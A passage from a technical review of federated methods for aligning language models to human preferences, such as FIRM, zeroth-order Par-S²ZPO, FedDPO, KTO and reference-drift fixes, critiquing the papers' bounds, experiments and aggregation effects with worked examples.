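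A second experiment did include comparisons. Fan and colleagues chose ten users from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, and trained a model to predict which films each user would rate four stars or higher. They simulated the users' feedback by adding noise to their real ratings. The feedback indicated whether a prediction was too high or too low and which of two films the user preferred, and each client fitted its own reward model to this feedback.

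Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.7% over five rounds, averaged over five runs. The paper describes this as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but it reports that individual clients ranged from 55.5% to 75.3% in the final round. An average can't be higher than its highest component, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else. The paper reports no central baseline for this task.

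### Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness on each client

A single reward also hides conflicts between goals. A more helpful answer to a question about medicines may be less safe, and a very cautious answer may be useless. *FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) gives each client separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the client resolves the conflict before sending anything.

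The client computes one PPO gradient $g_j$ for each goal and combines them using weights $a_j$ that are never negative and add up to one. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_j g_j\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_j a_j^2$$

Without the $\beta$ term, this gives the shortest possible combination of the gradients. Unless that combination is zero, a small enough step along it improves every goal. Suppose the helpfulness gradient is (2, 1) and the harmlessness gradient is (−1, 1). Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel the conflicting first component and leave (0, 1), and a small step in that direction improves both goals.

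Small errors can change the weights completely. Suppose both gradients point in the same direction, but on client 1 the helpfulness gradient has length 1.00 and the harmlessness gradient 1.02, while on client 2 the lengths are reversed. The shortest combination uses only the shorter gradient, so client 1 puts all its weight on helpfulness and client 2 all its weight on harmlessness. With $\beta=0.1$, the weights become 60:40 on client 1 and 40:60 on client 2. Nourzad and colleagues call the instability "multi-objective disagreement drift" and note that random noise can cause it even when all clients have the same data and goals.

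The difference in weights can make the problem look worse than it is, though. In this example, the two clients would make almost the same update because their gradients point the same way. The drift does damage only when the gradients also differ in direction. Raising $\beta$ makes the weights more equal, and in the limit each client averages its goals. That would stop the clients' weights from diverging, but the average might improve one goal at the expense of the other.

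Each client resolves the conflict between goals locally, so it sends the server only one set of parameters per round, as in FedAvg. If the server resolved the conflict instead, each client would have to send one gradient per goal, which would total 320 MB per round with two goals and 160 MB adapters.

Nourzad and colleagues prove that a simplified version of FIRM, which uses a basic actor-critic method instead of PPO, approaches a Pareto-stationary point, up to some remaining error. At such a point, some weighting of the goals' gradients cancels out, so no small change clearly improves all goals at once. The theorem and its detailed derivation differ on how far larger batches would reduce disagreement between clients. In the theorem, the disagreement error is proportional to the learning rate times the number of local steps, divided by $\beta$ and by the square root of the batch size, so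 large batches would almost eliminate it. In the derivation, the effects of noise, local steps and differences between clients are added rather than multiplied, and larger batches reduce only the noise, so clients whose reward models really differ could still disagree, however much data they use per step.

### How FIRM performed

The main experiment used eight clients to train LoRA adapters for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. The prompts, divided unevenly among the clients, came from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Two public reward models based on GPT-2 scored the responses. At 16 bits, the policy's base weights and both reward models together take up 5 to 6 GB, which some phones could hold. Nourzad and colleagues chose the small model with such devices in mind but ran the experiments on H100s, so the results don't show how long training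 would take on a phone.

FIRM reached higher and steadier helpfulness scores than FedCMOO, in which the server chooses one set of weights for all clients. Their harmlessness scores were similar. Nourzad and colleagues had adapted FedCMOO from supervised learning and left out its usual compression, so compression did not put it at a disadvantage. They suggest that FIRM did better because its clients can adjust their weights at every step, while FedCMOO's clients have to wait for the server.

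They also tested two clients with and without the $\beta$ term. Without it, the clients' weights diverged, helpfulness levelled off at about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and harmlessness stayed low. With $\beta=0.05$, the weights stayed closer together and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness improved. Because the rewards changed too, this is better evidence than the plots of weights alone. The method also allows a separate penalty for each goal in place of $\beta$, and lowering the penalty on one goal raised that goal's final score.

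In another test, half the clients replaced their helpfulness reward model with one from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The weights hardly changed, and the rewards stayed close to those from the run with identical reward models. This shows some tolerance for different ways of measuring helpfulness. It is much weaker evidence about clients who want different things, because both models were built to reward helpful answers. A harder test would give one client a reward model that scores brief answers higher and another a model that scores long ones higher.

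FIRM keeps the prompts local, but all its reward models existed before training began, so no client contributed any preferences of its own. Someone still has to train the reward models. Hospitals with too few comparisons to train a reward model alone could train one jointly, as in FedBis but with a model that outputs scores instead of choices, and then use it for PPO on their own prompts.

### Training by trial and error

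*Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026) presents a method, Par-S²ZPO, that uses neither a reward model nor backpropagation. It makes small random changes to the policy, and people judge whether the policy's behaviour has improved.

1. The server assigns each client a separate block of the policy's parameters. It then draws a random +1 or −1 for every parameter and sends the list to all clients.
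2. Each client makes a copy of the policy in which it shifts the parameters in its own block slightly, in the directions given by the list.
3. The client runs both versions and shows recordings of their behaviour to a local panel, which votes for the better set.
4. The client reports +1 if the panel preferred the changed version and −1 if it preferred the original.
5. Everyone moves each block in the direction its panel favoured, which means reversing the random changes that a panel rejected.

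Suppose a policy has four parameters, the list is +1, −1, −1, +1, and two clients have two parameters each. Client 1's panel prefers the changed version and client 2's panel prefers the original. The four parameters then move up, down, up and down by the same small amount.

Each client sends one bit per update. The list of random signs takes one bit per parameter, which is 5 MB for an adapter with 40 million parameters and 875 MB for a full 7-billion-parameter model. The clients could avoid transferring the list by generating it from a shared random seed. They also need less memory because they run the policy without computing gradients. With five clients, each stores the current policy and a changed copy of one fifth of it, which takes 40% less memory than two complete policies.

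Wang and colleagues bound the average size of the remaining gradient, which is zero when no small change would improve the policy. If the blocks are random and the gradient is spread evenly among them, the bound is

$$\sqrt{d}\cdot\tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2NDH}{M}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_D^*}+\sqrt{\varsigma_P^{-1}\big(\sqrt{4/N}\big)}\right)$$

The policy has $d$ parameters, and training uses $M$ recordings in total, each $H$ steps long. For every update, a client's panel compares $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ recordings in each batch. The quantity $\epsilon_D^*$ measures how different two policies must be for a panel to tell them apart reliably. The last term reflects mistakes in the vote. The symbol $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

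The number of clients doesn't appear in the bound, so ten clients need about as many recordings in total as one, but they can finish in a tenth as many updates. More updates don't correct the panels' errors. Larger batches reduce those errors but leave fewer updates for the same number of recordings.

### From simulated robots to language models

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, using policies with only about 5,000 to 6,000 parameters. They first trained each policy with ordinary PPO, so the experiments tested fine-tuning rather than learning from scratch. With the same total number of recordings, scores averaged over 20 runs were similar for 1, 5, 10 and 15 clients in three tasks. In the fourth, Walker2D, a single client scored 2,434 and five clients scored 2,649. These results are consistent with the theory that dividing the work among clients doesn't increase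 the total number of recordings needed.

With five clients, Par-S²ZPO also beat a version of FedAvg in all four tasks. In that version, clients also made random changes and asked a panel to judge them, and the server averaged the preferred changes. The experiment therefore supports dividing the parameters into blocks, but it doesn't compare the method with federated PPO.

The experiments used an extra panel on the server, which compared the policy before and after each update and rejected updates that made it worse. The theory doesn't include this panel. In a real federation, the server would need people for the panel, and the task would have to be one they could judge without seeing the clients' data.

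The simulated panels were also large, each with 100 members who judged independently and shared the same reward. If the changed policy earned 10 points more than the original, each member had a 60% chance of choosing it, but the majority chose it about 97% of the time. A phone normally has one user, who would choose it only 60% of the time. Even with a single client, 150 updates required 15,000 individual judgements, not counting those of the server's panel.

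Real clients may also disagree, and Par-S²ZPO doesn't average their preferences within a block. If one hospital prefers cautious answers and another prefers direct ones, each decides how its own block of the network changes. Reassigning the blocks at random would give both hospitals influence over the whole network over time, but the theory assumes that all the panels have the same preferences.

Language models would need far more feedback if the bound is a good guide. The number of recordings, $M$, has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters to keep the term that depends on it constant. An adapter with 40 million parameters would need about 7,000 times as many recordings as these robot policies. This is a worst-case estimate, so a real model might need far fewer. But people would still have to compare many pairs of answers from two nearly identical models for each bit of information.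 A client could save its users' time by having a reward model make the comparisons, with the usual risk of over-optimisation.

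## Does removing the reward model remove the difficulty?

DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, so a client needs no reward model, no critic and no newly generated text. Its loss is an average over comparisons, which suits FedAvg. But the clients must still fit one policy to preferences that may conflict, and DPO also requires every client to compare that policy with the same reference model.

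### Why OpenFedLLM uses DPO

In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a software framework for fine-tuning language models on distributed data. They chose DPO over RLHF for two reasons. RLHF trains a reward model before it trains the policy, so a federation would have to run two training processes one after the other. RLHF can also be unstable, and a failed run is harder to recover from in a federation because debugging or restarting involves every client. Ye and colleagues didn't run federated RLHF for comparison, but both reasons are plausible.

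A DPO client needs only the policy and the reference policy. With LoRA, one base model can again serve as both. If the reference never changes, the client can compute the reference log-probabilities once and store two numbers per comparison, which takes 80 kilobytes for 10,000 comparisons. DPO therefore requires much less of a client than PPO, but still more than FedBis, whose clients train a selector that can be far smaller than the policy.

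### One round of FedDPO

The federated version, FedDPO, changes only the loss that clients minimise in FedAvg. Before training, the server sends every client the same fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy becomes the reference policy. In each round, every chosen client starts from the current policy and takes $E$ gradient steps on the DPO loss. For each step, it draws a small batch of its own comparisons and computes the margin $\omega$ for each one. The server then averages the returned parameters, as in FedAvg.

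The margin measures how much more the policy favours the preferred response than the reference does:

$$\omega=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

For one comparison, the gradient step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\omega)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)$$

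At the start of training, the margin is zero and the weight $\sigma(-\omega)$ is 0.5. A comparison the policy gets right by a margin of 2.20 has a weight of 0.1, and one it gets wrong by the same margin has a weight of 0.9.

Implementing FedDPO from the loss is safer than copying the published gradient, which has a sign error in two papers. Jiang omits the minus sign in front of the gradient, so the printed update would make the rejected response more likely. Jiang and colleagues omit the minus sign inside the sigmoid, so the weight would grow as the policy improved. Both papers include experiments with falling losses, so the errors are probably in the text and not in the code.

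The margin plays the same role as the reward gap in a reward model, so the earlier example of two clients who chose A in 90 and 30 of 100 comparisons still applies. One local step per round leads to a margin of 0.41, and fitting each client's policy fully before averaging leads to 0.68. DPO divides the margin by β to get the policy's log-odds, which turns a fairly small averaging error in the margin into a large one in the policy. With β = 0.1 and a reference that treats A and B equally, the odds in favour of A are about 58 to one with one local step per round and 850 to one with full local fitting.

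### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO on a chat model that followed instructions but had no training in human values, such as refusing harmful requests. Five clients each held part of the data, and in each of 100 rounds, two of them ran ten local training steps each. The adapter had 4.2 million parameters, so an upload at 32 bits per parameter would be about 17 megabytes. The tests ran on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

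One test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored for quality, and the other used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. MT-Bench rates answers to general questions on a ten-point scale.

| Method | MT-Bench, UltraFeedback | MT-Bench, HH-RLHF | Harmful requests refused, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.05 | 4.05 | 16% |
| One client alone | 4.35 | 4.10 | 31% |
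| FedAvg | 4.52 | 4.20 | 39% |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 4.12 | 19% |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 4.22 | 45% |
| FedAvgM | 4.39 | 4.22 | 43% |

The last three methods are variants of FedAvg. FedProx penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, SCAFFOLD corrects their gradients for drift, and FedAvgM adds momentum to the server's updates.

FedAvg did better than a single client on every measure, which gives a client good reason to join. The variants were less reliable. In Ye and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, SCAFFOLD's average is lower than local training's, although they write that all the federated methods consistently beat local training there. Some of the gains are tiny. On a further test of harmlessness, FedAvg scored 75.86% and the single client 74.14%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 1/58, which suggests that it had 58 questions and that FedAvg led by one.

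The federation also processed more data. In 1,000 steps of 32 comparisons each, a single client processes 32,000 comparisons, while a federation that trains two clients per round processes 64,000. Ye and colleagues didn't train a model on the pooled data, so the experiment measures the benefit of joining a federation but not the loss from keeping the data apart. They also split UltraFeedback among the clients at random, so no client had distinctive preferences.

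FedDPO doesn't always help. In Wu and colleagues' summarisation experiment, it left the Gemma policy worse than the starting model.

### The convergence bound

Jiang offers what he presents as the first convergence analysis of DPO on distributed data. It bounds a quantity $G$, which is the expected squared length of the gradient of the overall loss, averaged over the rounds. A gradient of zero means that no small change to the policy would reduce the loss. With all $N$ clients in every round, the stated bound is

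$$G\le\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta ER}+\frac{2L\eta\zeta^2}{N}+8L^2\eta^2E\kappa^2$$

The first term is the optimisation error, which shrinks with more training. Here $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $R$ is the number of rounds.

The second term comes from sampling noise. Each step uses a small batch, so its gradient differs from the gradient on all the client's data, with variance $\zeta^2$. Averaging over more clients reduces this noise. $L$ is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move.

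The third term comes from client drift. $\kappa^2$ measures heterogeneity as the average squared distance between each client's gradient and the overall gradient. It is zero if all clients have the same loss.

In one example, $L=10$, $\eta=0.001$, $E=10$, $N=10$, the noise variance is 4, the heterogeneity is 1 and the initial gap is 0.5. The step size $\eta$ is within the theorem's limit of $1/(8LE)$, or 0.00125.

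| Source of error | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Sampling noise | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Drift | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.116 | 0.026 |

More rounds can't bring the total below 0.016 at this step size. Halving the step size would lower that floor to 0.006 but double the optimisation error. At 10,000 rounds the total is 0.026 with either step size. At 100,000 rounds it is 0.008 with the smaller step and 0.017 with the larger one.

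If only some clients take part in each round, the theorem requires smaller steps. With five of the ten clients per round, it allows steps of at most about 0.0003. The bound after 1,000 rounds is then about 0.37, mostly because smaller steps make slower progress. The bound's noise term accounts only for each client's random draw of comparisons. But the server also draws clients at random, and if half of them want the opposite of the other half, a small sample can move the model in the wrong direction however many comparisons each client has. A complete bound for this case needs a term that combines $\kappa^2$ with the number of participants.

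### How DPO enters the theory

Most of this bound would apply to any smooth loss. Its connection to DPO lies in the constants, which Jiang derives for a log-linear policy. Such a policy has a fixed list of numerical features for every possible action, gives each action a weighted sum of its features as a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the weights. The constants are

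$$L=(\beta^2C_{\mathrm{mix}}+2\beta)\,\zeta_\phi^2H,\qquad \zeta^2=4\beta^2C_{\mathrm{mix}}\,\zeta_\phi^2H$$

Here $H$ is the trajectory length, which for a language model would be the number of tokens in a response. $\zeta_\phi^2$ bounds the size of the gradient at one token, and $C_{\mathrm{mix}}$ accounts for correlations between tokens. With β = 0.1, 200 tokens, and $\zeta_\phi^2$ and $C_{\mathrm{mix}}$ both equal to 1, $L$ is 42 and the noise variance is 8. Ten local steps would then require a step size below 0.0003. Doubling the response length would double $L$ and the noise variance and halve the maximum step size.

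A language model learns its features during training, so these formulas don't apply to it directly. Jiang acknowledges this and argues that the pattern should carry over, with different constants, to any policy whose log-probabilities change smoothly. That is reasonable for the pattern but doesn't give a usable step size. The derivation is also weak for log-linear policies, because it averages over responses drawn from the current policy, whereas DPO trains on stored responses that may come from other models or people. In those responses the gradients at different tokens may reinforce one another, so the noise could grow with the square of the length.

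### A constant missing from the bound

The proof doesn't establish the bound that Jiang states. Its last full calculation for the case where all clients take part contains a larger noise term and an extra $2\kappa^2$ that doesn't shrink with the step size or the number of rounds. With the numbers above, this bound is about 2.27 after 1,000 rounds instead of 0.116, and more training can't bring it below 2.

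Jiang removes the constant by claiming that a small enough step size makes $2\kappa^2$ no larger than two other terms in the bound. But those terms shrink with the step size while $2\kappa^2$ stays fixed, so smaller steps make the inequality harder to satisfy. In the example, the two terms add up to 0.032, far below 2. An appendix remark calls the final bound a coarser version of the calculation that absorbs constants, but no constant factor can absorb a term that stays fixed while the others go to zero.

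The extra term seems to come from the proof method rather than FedDPO itself. The proof compares each client's gradient with the overall gradient before averaging. If two clients have gradients of +1 and −1, each differs from the overall gradient by 1, even though their average equals it. Standard proofs for FedAvg average the gradients first, so this disagreement cancels at the start of each round and only the effect of drift remains.

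That effect probably grows faster with $E$ than it does in the published bound. A client that takes $E$ steps moves a distance roughly proportional to $\eta E$, and its gradient changes in proportion. Squaring that change gives $\eta^2E^2$, where Jiang's third term has $\eta^2E$. If the other constants stayed the same, the drift error in the example would be 0.08 instead of 0.008, and the total after 10,000 rounds would be 0.098. FedDPO can still converge despite the larger drift error.

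### Is some error unavoidable?

Jiang also states a lower bound, an error that no algorithm can avoid on every problem. If an algorithm samples at most $S$ clients per round and takes at most $E$ local steps, its error on some problems is supposed to be at least of order $E\kappa^2/S$, or in other cases $\zeta/\sqrt{SR}$. The first expression depends on neither the step size nor the number of rounds, but in the upper bound the heterogeneity error disappears as the step size goes to zero, so the two results conflict as stated.

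The limit of "at most $E$" steps is already a problem because it allows an algorithm to take only one. With one step and every client taking part, FedDPO is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled loss, which has no heterogeneity error.

The problem Jiang constructs for the proof leads to the same conclusion. The best value of a parameter is +1 for half the clients and −1 for the other half, so the best shared value is 0. If all clients start at 0 and take the same number of steps, the two halves move equally far in opposite directions and their average stays at 0. When the server samples only a few clients, the average fluctuates, but smaller steps reduce the fluctuation.

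In Jiang's argument, the squared error is about $(\eta E\kappa)^2/S$ and the step size is proportional to $1/E$. Substituting that step size cancels $E$ and leaves a constant times $\kappa^2/S$, not $E\kappa^2/S$. The results can be reconciled only by weakening the lower bound to the claim that, when the step size stays fixed and the server samples clients who disagree, extra rounds won't remove the error but smaller steps will.

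### Late updates

In practice, some clients will finish late and return a policy based on an old version of the shared model. Jiang's theorem on staleness adds a penalty for this, which his formula for the drift per round puts at order $\eta^3E(\kappa^2+\zeta^2)$ times the maximum delay. In the running example, a delay of five rounds would add about 0.00000025 times an unspecified constant.

Jiang's experiments show a much larger effect. On one dataset, the final gradient measure was about 0.30 without delays, 0.70 with delays of up to two rounds, and 0.72 with delays of up to five. On the other dataset, training with delays made almost no progress, which Jiang describes as an important gap between the theory and practice.

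The way the server combines late updates may explain much of the gap. In Jiang's description, the server replaces its model with the average of the returned models. If every client returns a five-round-old model with one round of new training, the server loses the progress made in between. With delays spread evenly from zero to five rounds, training would advance at about 1/3.5 of its normal speed, so 80 rounds would achieve roughly what 23 achieve without delays. The server could keep that progress if clients sent only the changes they made and it added those to the current model, though the changes would still be somewhat out of date.

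### Tests on DistilGPT-2

These experiments used DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, and five clients with 120 comparisons each. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF or from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which ranks Reddit answers by votes. Jiang kept only the last 300 characters of each text. Training ran for 80 rounds, normally with three local steps of four comparisons each, using three random seeds.

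The experiments don't show that the clients' preferences differed much. He describes the clients as heterogeneous because their data don't overlap, but five separate slices of one dataset can still be statistically alike.

The table gives the final gradient measure, for which lower is better.

| Setting | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 local step | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 local steps | 0.10 | 0.46 |
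| 6 local steps | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 client per round | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 3 clients per round | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 5 clients per round | 0.10 | 0.67 |

More local steps helped a lot, but they also meant more training. Over 80 rounds, a client takes 80 steps at one per round and 480 at six. A test of drift would hold the total constant, for example by comparing 480 rounds of one step with 80 rounds of six. Jiang notes that drift was negligible at this learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, a thousand times higher, more local steps still led to a better final result, but during training the gradient was sometimes larger with three steps than with one.

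The participation results partly fit the theory, in which noise falls in proportion to $1/S$. Jiang says they lie on or close to a straight line when plotted against $1/S$. On SHP, a line through the results for one and five clients would predict 0.18 for three clients, but the actual figure was 0.29. On HH-RLHF, three clients did slightly better than five. Two rows of the table appear to describe the same configuration, with five clients and three local steps. They agree on SHP, but on HH-RLHF their values are 0.46 and 0.67, so differences of 0.2 may not mean much.

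Several results equal 1.0, the limit at which Jiang clipped the gradients. If he measured the gradients after clipping, any improvement above that limit would still appear as a flat line at 1.0.

Central DPO converged slowest of all the methods, but this may be because it processed fewer comparisons. According to Jiang's appendix, the central run used four comparisons per step, while the five clients together used 20. The clients also took three steps per round, so they processed 60 comparisons per round and 4,800 in total, or eight passes over the data. If the central run took one step per round, it processed 320 comparisons, about half of one pass. A fair central baseline would process as many comparisons as the clients did, with a learning rate tuned to its batch size. Without that baseline, these experiments can't show whether distributing the data hurts training, or by how much. They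 also measure only gradients and training loss, so they don't show whether anyone would prefer the resulting answers.

### When clients have different references

The second requirement of FedDPO, a common reference policy, is the subject of the position paper by Jiang and colleagues. They define reference drift as the difference between the implicit rewards that two clients compute for the same response under the same policy. The policy cancels from this difference, which leaves

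$$\Delta r_{ij}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(j)}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(i)}(y|x)}$$

Suppose two clients each prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, and β = 1. Client 1's reference policy chooses A 73% of the time and client 2's chooses it 27% of the time. DPO adds the same amount to the log-odds of each reference policy, so client 1's best policy chooses A 80% of the time and client 2's chooses it 36% of the time. Although their preferences are identical, the clients pull the shared policy towards different targets.

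Jiang and colleagues claim that reference drift can stop training altogether. In their example, two clients hold opposite preferences about one pair of responses, and each client's reference slightly favours the response that client prefers. If the policy starts out treating both responses equally, the clients' gradients cancel and the policy doesn't change. According to the paper, this wouldn't happen if the clients shared a reference.

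But the opposite labels cause the cancellation. If both clients use a reference that treats the responses equally, each gradient has a weight of 0.5 and the two still cancel exactly. With a shared reference that slightly favours one response, the policy would move, but only until it matched the reference, which satisfies neither client. The example with identical preferences isolates the effect of the references much better. Training doesn't stall in that example, and reference drift distorts the result slightly. The average loss is lowest when the shared policy chooses A about 63% of the time, compared with 60% under a shared neutral reference.

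Clients can also easily avoid using different references. OpenFedLLM keeps the reference fixed throughout training, and Jiang's experiments also use a frozen copy. The references can diverge if clients start from different models or update their references separately. A developer might want to update them because a fixed reference keeps the policy close to an increasingly old model.

### Resetting the reference

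For that case, Jiang and colleagues propose the synchronised reference update (SRU). Every few rounds, the server sends out the current shared policy, and all clients adopt it as their new reference. In another version, the server resets the reference when the clients' margins diverge too much.

Resetting the references keeps them equal but changes the objective. After a reset, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from a recent version instead of from the original model. Repeated resets can therefore turn a modest majority preference into a near-certainty. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, β = 1, and the original reference chooses each equally often. If training finishes before each reset, the first fit produces a policy that chooses A 60% of the time. Each later fit multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, so the share rises to 69% after the second fit and 98% after the tenth.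 Real training would probably not finish between resets, but the share would still rise. A developer who uses resets should also track the policy's distance from the original model.

The test of SRU used a very small GPT-2-style model. The paper gives its size as 16 million parameters, but the dimensions it lists add up to only about 4 million. The model had no pretrained weights, and the paper describes no earlier stage in which it learned to produce language. Training changed only the model's adapters, which had 4,096 parameters. Five simulated clients held 120 comparisons in total; three had mostly HH-RLHF data and two had mostly SHP data. Training lasted 50 rounds, and SRU reset the reference every four rounds.

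The final DPO loss was about 0.42 with central training, 0.62 with SRU and between 0.68 and 0.70 without SRU. Jiang and colleagues interpret the loss without SRU as stagnation caused by reference drift, and the improvement to 0.62 as direct evidence that SRU works.

DPO's loss is 0.693 (−log 0.5) when the policy equals its reference, because the margin is then zero. A final loss of 0.69 therefore normally means the policy has learned nothing. But if each client used the model it received at the start of a round as its reference, the loss would return to 0.693 every round even if the policy kept improving. If the reference instead stayed frozen from a common starting point, reference drift can't explain the stagnation. The paper's description of the run without SRU fits either possibility. A serverless run in the same experiment did freeze its references, and it reached a loss of 0.55, the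 lowest of any distributed method.

The loss with SRU isn't comparable with the central one either. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a margin of about 0.15 over a reference no more than four rounds old, while 0.42 corresponds to a margin of about 0.65, presumably over the original model. If the policy had gained a margin of 0.15 in each of 12 complete intervals and the gains had added up, its margin over the original model would be about 1.8 and its loss 0.15, far lower than the central run's 0.42. But it could equally have gained and lost the same margin repeatedly.

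Comparing the methods requires evaluating every policy against the same reference. The paper does this in another measurement, the share of 60 held-out comparisons on which the policy has a positive margin over the initial model. Central training reached about 67%, and all the distributed methods scored lower. With only 60 comparisons, each score has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the experiment is too small to establish that SRU helps. Most of the comparison between runs with and without SRU also involved added privacy noise. A more informative experiment would give a pretrained model to clients with identical preferences, vary only their references, and include a run with one frozen reference.

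Jiang and colleagues also suggest methods such as SimPO and ORPO, which use no reference model and so can't suffer from reference drift. They warn that SimPO may be sensitive to differences in length between clients' data and that ORPO may overfit more on each client.

### Feedback without pairs

DPO also needs comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which many clients won't have. A doctor who reads one answer and marks it as unhelpful has given feedback that DPO can't use. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can, because it trains on single responses that people have marked as good or bad. *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025) compares KTO with DPO in a federation, using an adapted version of the OpenFedLLM code.

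KTO keeps DPO's implicit reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, but compares it with a baseline $z$ instead of with another response. In its simplest form, the loss is $1-\sigma(r-z)$ for a good response and $1-\sigma(z-r)$ for a bad one. The baseline estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference.

Training on ratings of single responses makes it possible to include clients with only a "like" button, which may matter more to a federation than a small difference in benchmark scores. But unlike comparisons, ratings depend on how lenient users are. If one client marks 90% of responses as good and another marks 50%, the first may have better responses or more lenient users.

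KTO's calculation is also slightly harder to split across clients. Developers usually estimate the baseline from the training batch, so clients with different prompts will get different baselines even with the same policy. Averaging their gradients then doesn't exactly reproduce training on a pooled batch. The clients could correct this by sending their estimates to the server and using the average, which adds only one number to what each client sends. They would still need a common reference policy.

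### Which difficulties remain

DPO removes the separate reward-modelling stage and the need to generate and score responses on clients. Unlike FedBis, it also trains on the clients' own prompts.

However, FedDPO trains the policy on comparisons that clients have already collected, which go out of date as the policy changes. It has no selector to judge new responses in the meantime.

Small datasets remain a problem too. As with a reward model, unanimous comparisons have no finite best fit, so training can push the rejected response's probability towards zero at any value of β. A client with 20 comparisons that takes 30 steps of four comparisons passes over its dataset six times per round. An RLHF developer can check a reward model for overfitting before using it to train a policy, but in FedDPO the policy itself overfits, so the clients need to set some comparisons aside and stop training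 early.

Disagreement between clients is the largest difficulty that DPO leaves in place. If half the clients prefer A, the other half prefer B and all their weights are equal, the gradient is zero when the policy matches a neutral reference. Training has then succeeded by the standard of Jiang's theorems, although every client would prefer a different policy to this one. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, accept that a single shared policy conflicts with differing preferences, and also give each client a private adapter.

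## Whose preferences win when clients disagree?

Papers on federated preference learning often use "heterogeneity" both for clients who ask about different things and for clients who disagree about the same responses. Averaging forces a compromise only when clients would label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, as when one doctor prefers the brief answer to a question and another prefers the detailed one. Jiang and Sarkar argue for personal models with an example of the first kind, contrasting an intensive-care professional with a casual user who rates restaurant suggestions. One model can serve both people without compromise by giving careful medical answers and lively restaurant tips.

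### Different prompts and opposite labels

If clients have different prompts but share the same judgements, a large enough model can fit all of them at once. Every client's gradient is then zero, so further local training doesn't change the model. Taking several local steps per round can slow progress towards that point, but averaging more often or taking smaller steps fixes this.

When clients give opposite labels, a shared model has extra loss that more communication can't remove. In the earlier example, two clients compared the same responses, and one chose A in 90 of 100 cases while the other chose it in 30. The best shared model predicts 60% for A and has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.47 if each client had its own model. Pooling the data wouldn't remove the extra 0.20 either, because the best model for the pooled data also predicts 60%.

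The heterogeneity constant in the FedDPO bound, κ², doesn't distinguish different prompts from opposite labels during training, because both make clients' gradients differ. By the end of training, the gradients all approach zero if clients share the same judgements, but in this example they settle at −0.3 and +0.3. However, a model too small to fit compatible preferences can also leave clients with nonzero gradients. A more direct test would send every client the same few hundred pairs on public prompts and count how often their labels differ. This would take up people's time, but it wouldn't reveal anyone's private prompts.

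### How one reward model combines mixed preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how a single reward model compromises between people who disagree. If people compare every pair of options equally often, the model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting score that adds up an option's share of the vote against each of the others.

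The result follows from the slope of the loss, which must be zero at the minimum. For each option $a$, this requires

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $a$. The left-hand side rises with $r_a$, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. An answer's Borda count is the sum of its vote shares against each of the others. A gets 60% against both B and C, so its count is 1.2. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for 1.4. C gets 40% against A and nothing against B, for 0.4. B therefore wins, although most people put A first.

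Solving the equations gives B a reward 0.31 higher than A's. The model therefore predicts that people choose A over B 42% of the time, but they actually do so 60% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference policy, DPO's best policy gives answer B about 21 times as often as A.

Nobody ranks C first, but including it changes the result. Without C, A would lead B by 0.41. The outcome therefore depends on which responses people compare, which in a federation may depend on what the clients' own models generate. Long local training changes the rule again, because it gives clients with lopsided preferences more weight in the average.

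Many people would accept B as the fairer compromise, because it is everybody's first or second choice, while 40% of people put A last. But the developer never chose this rule and may not know that the loss function applies it. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest fitting a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single score. A wide range shows the developer that people disagree, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

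### Choosing a rule deliberately

One alternative is to fit a separate reward function for each user and combine them with an explicit rule, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Most users supply too few comparisons for a reward function of their own, so the method shares part of the work. The reward of user $i$ for a trajectory $\tau$ is

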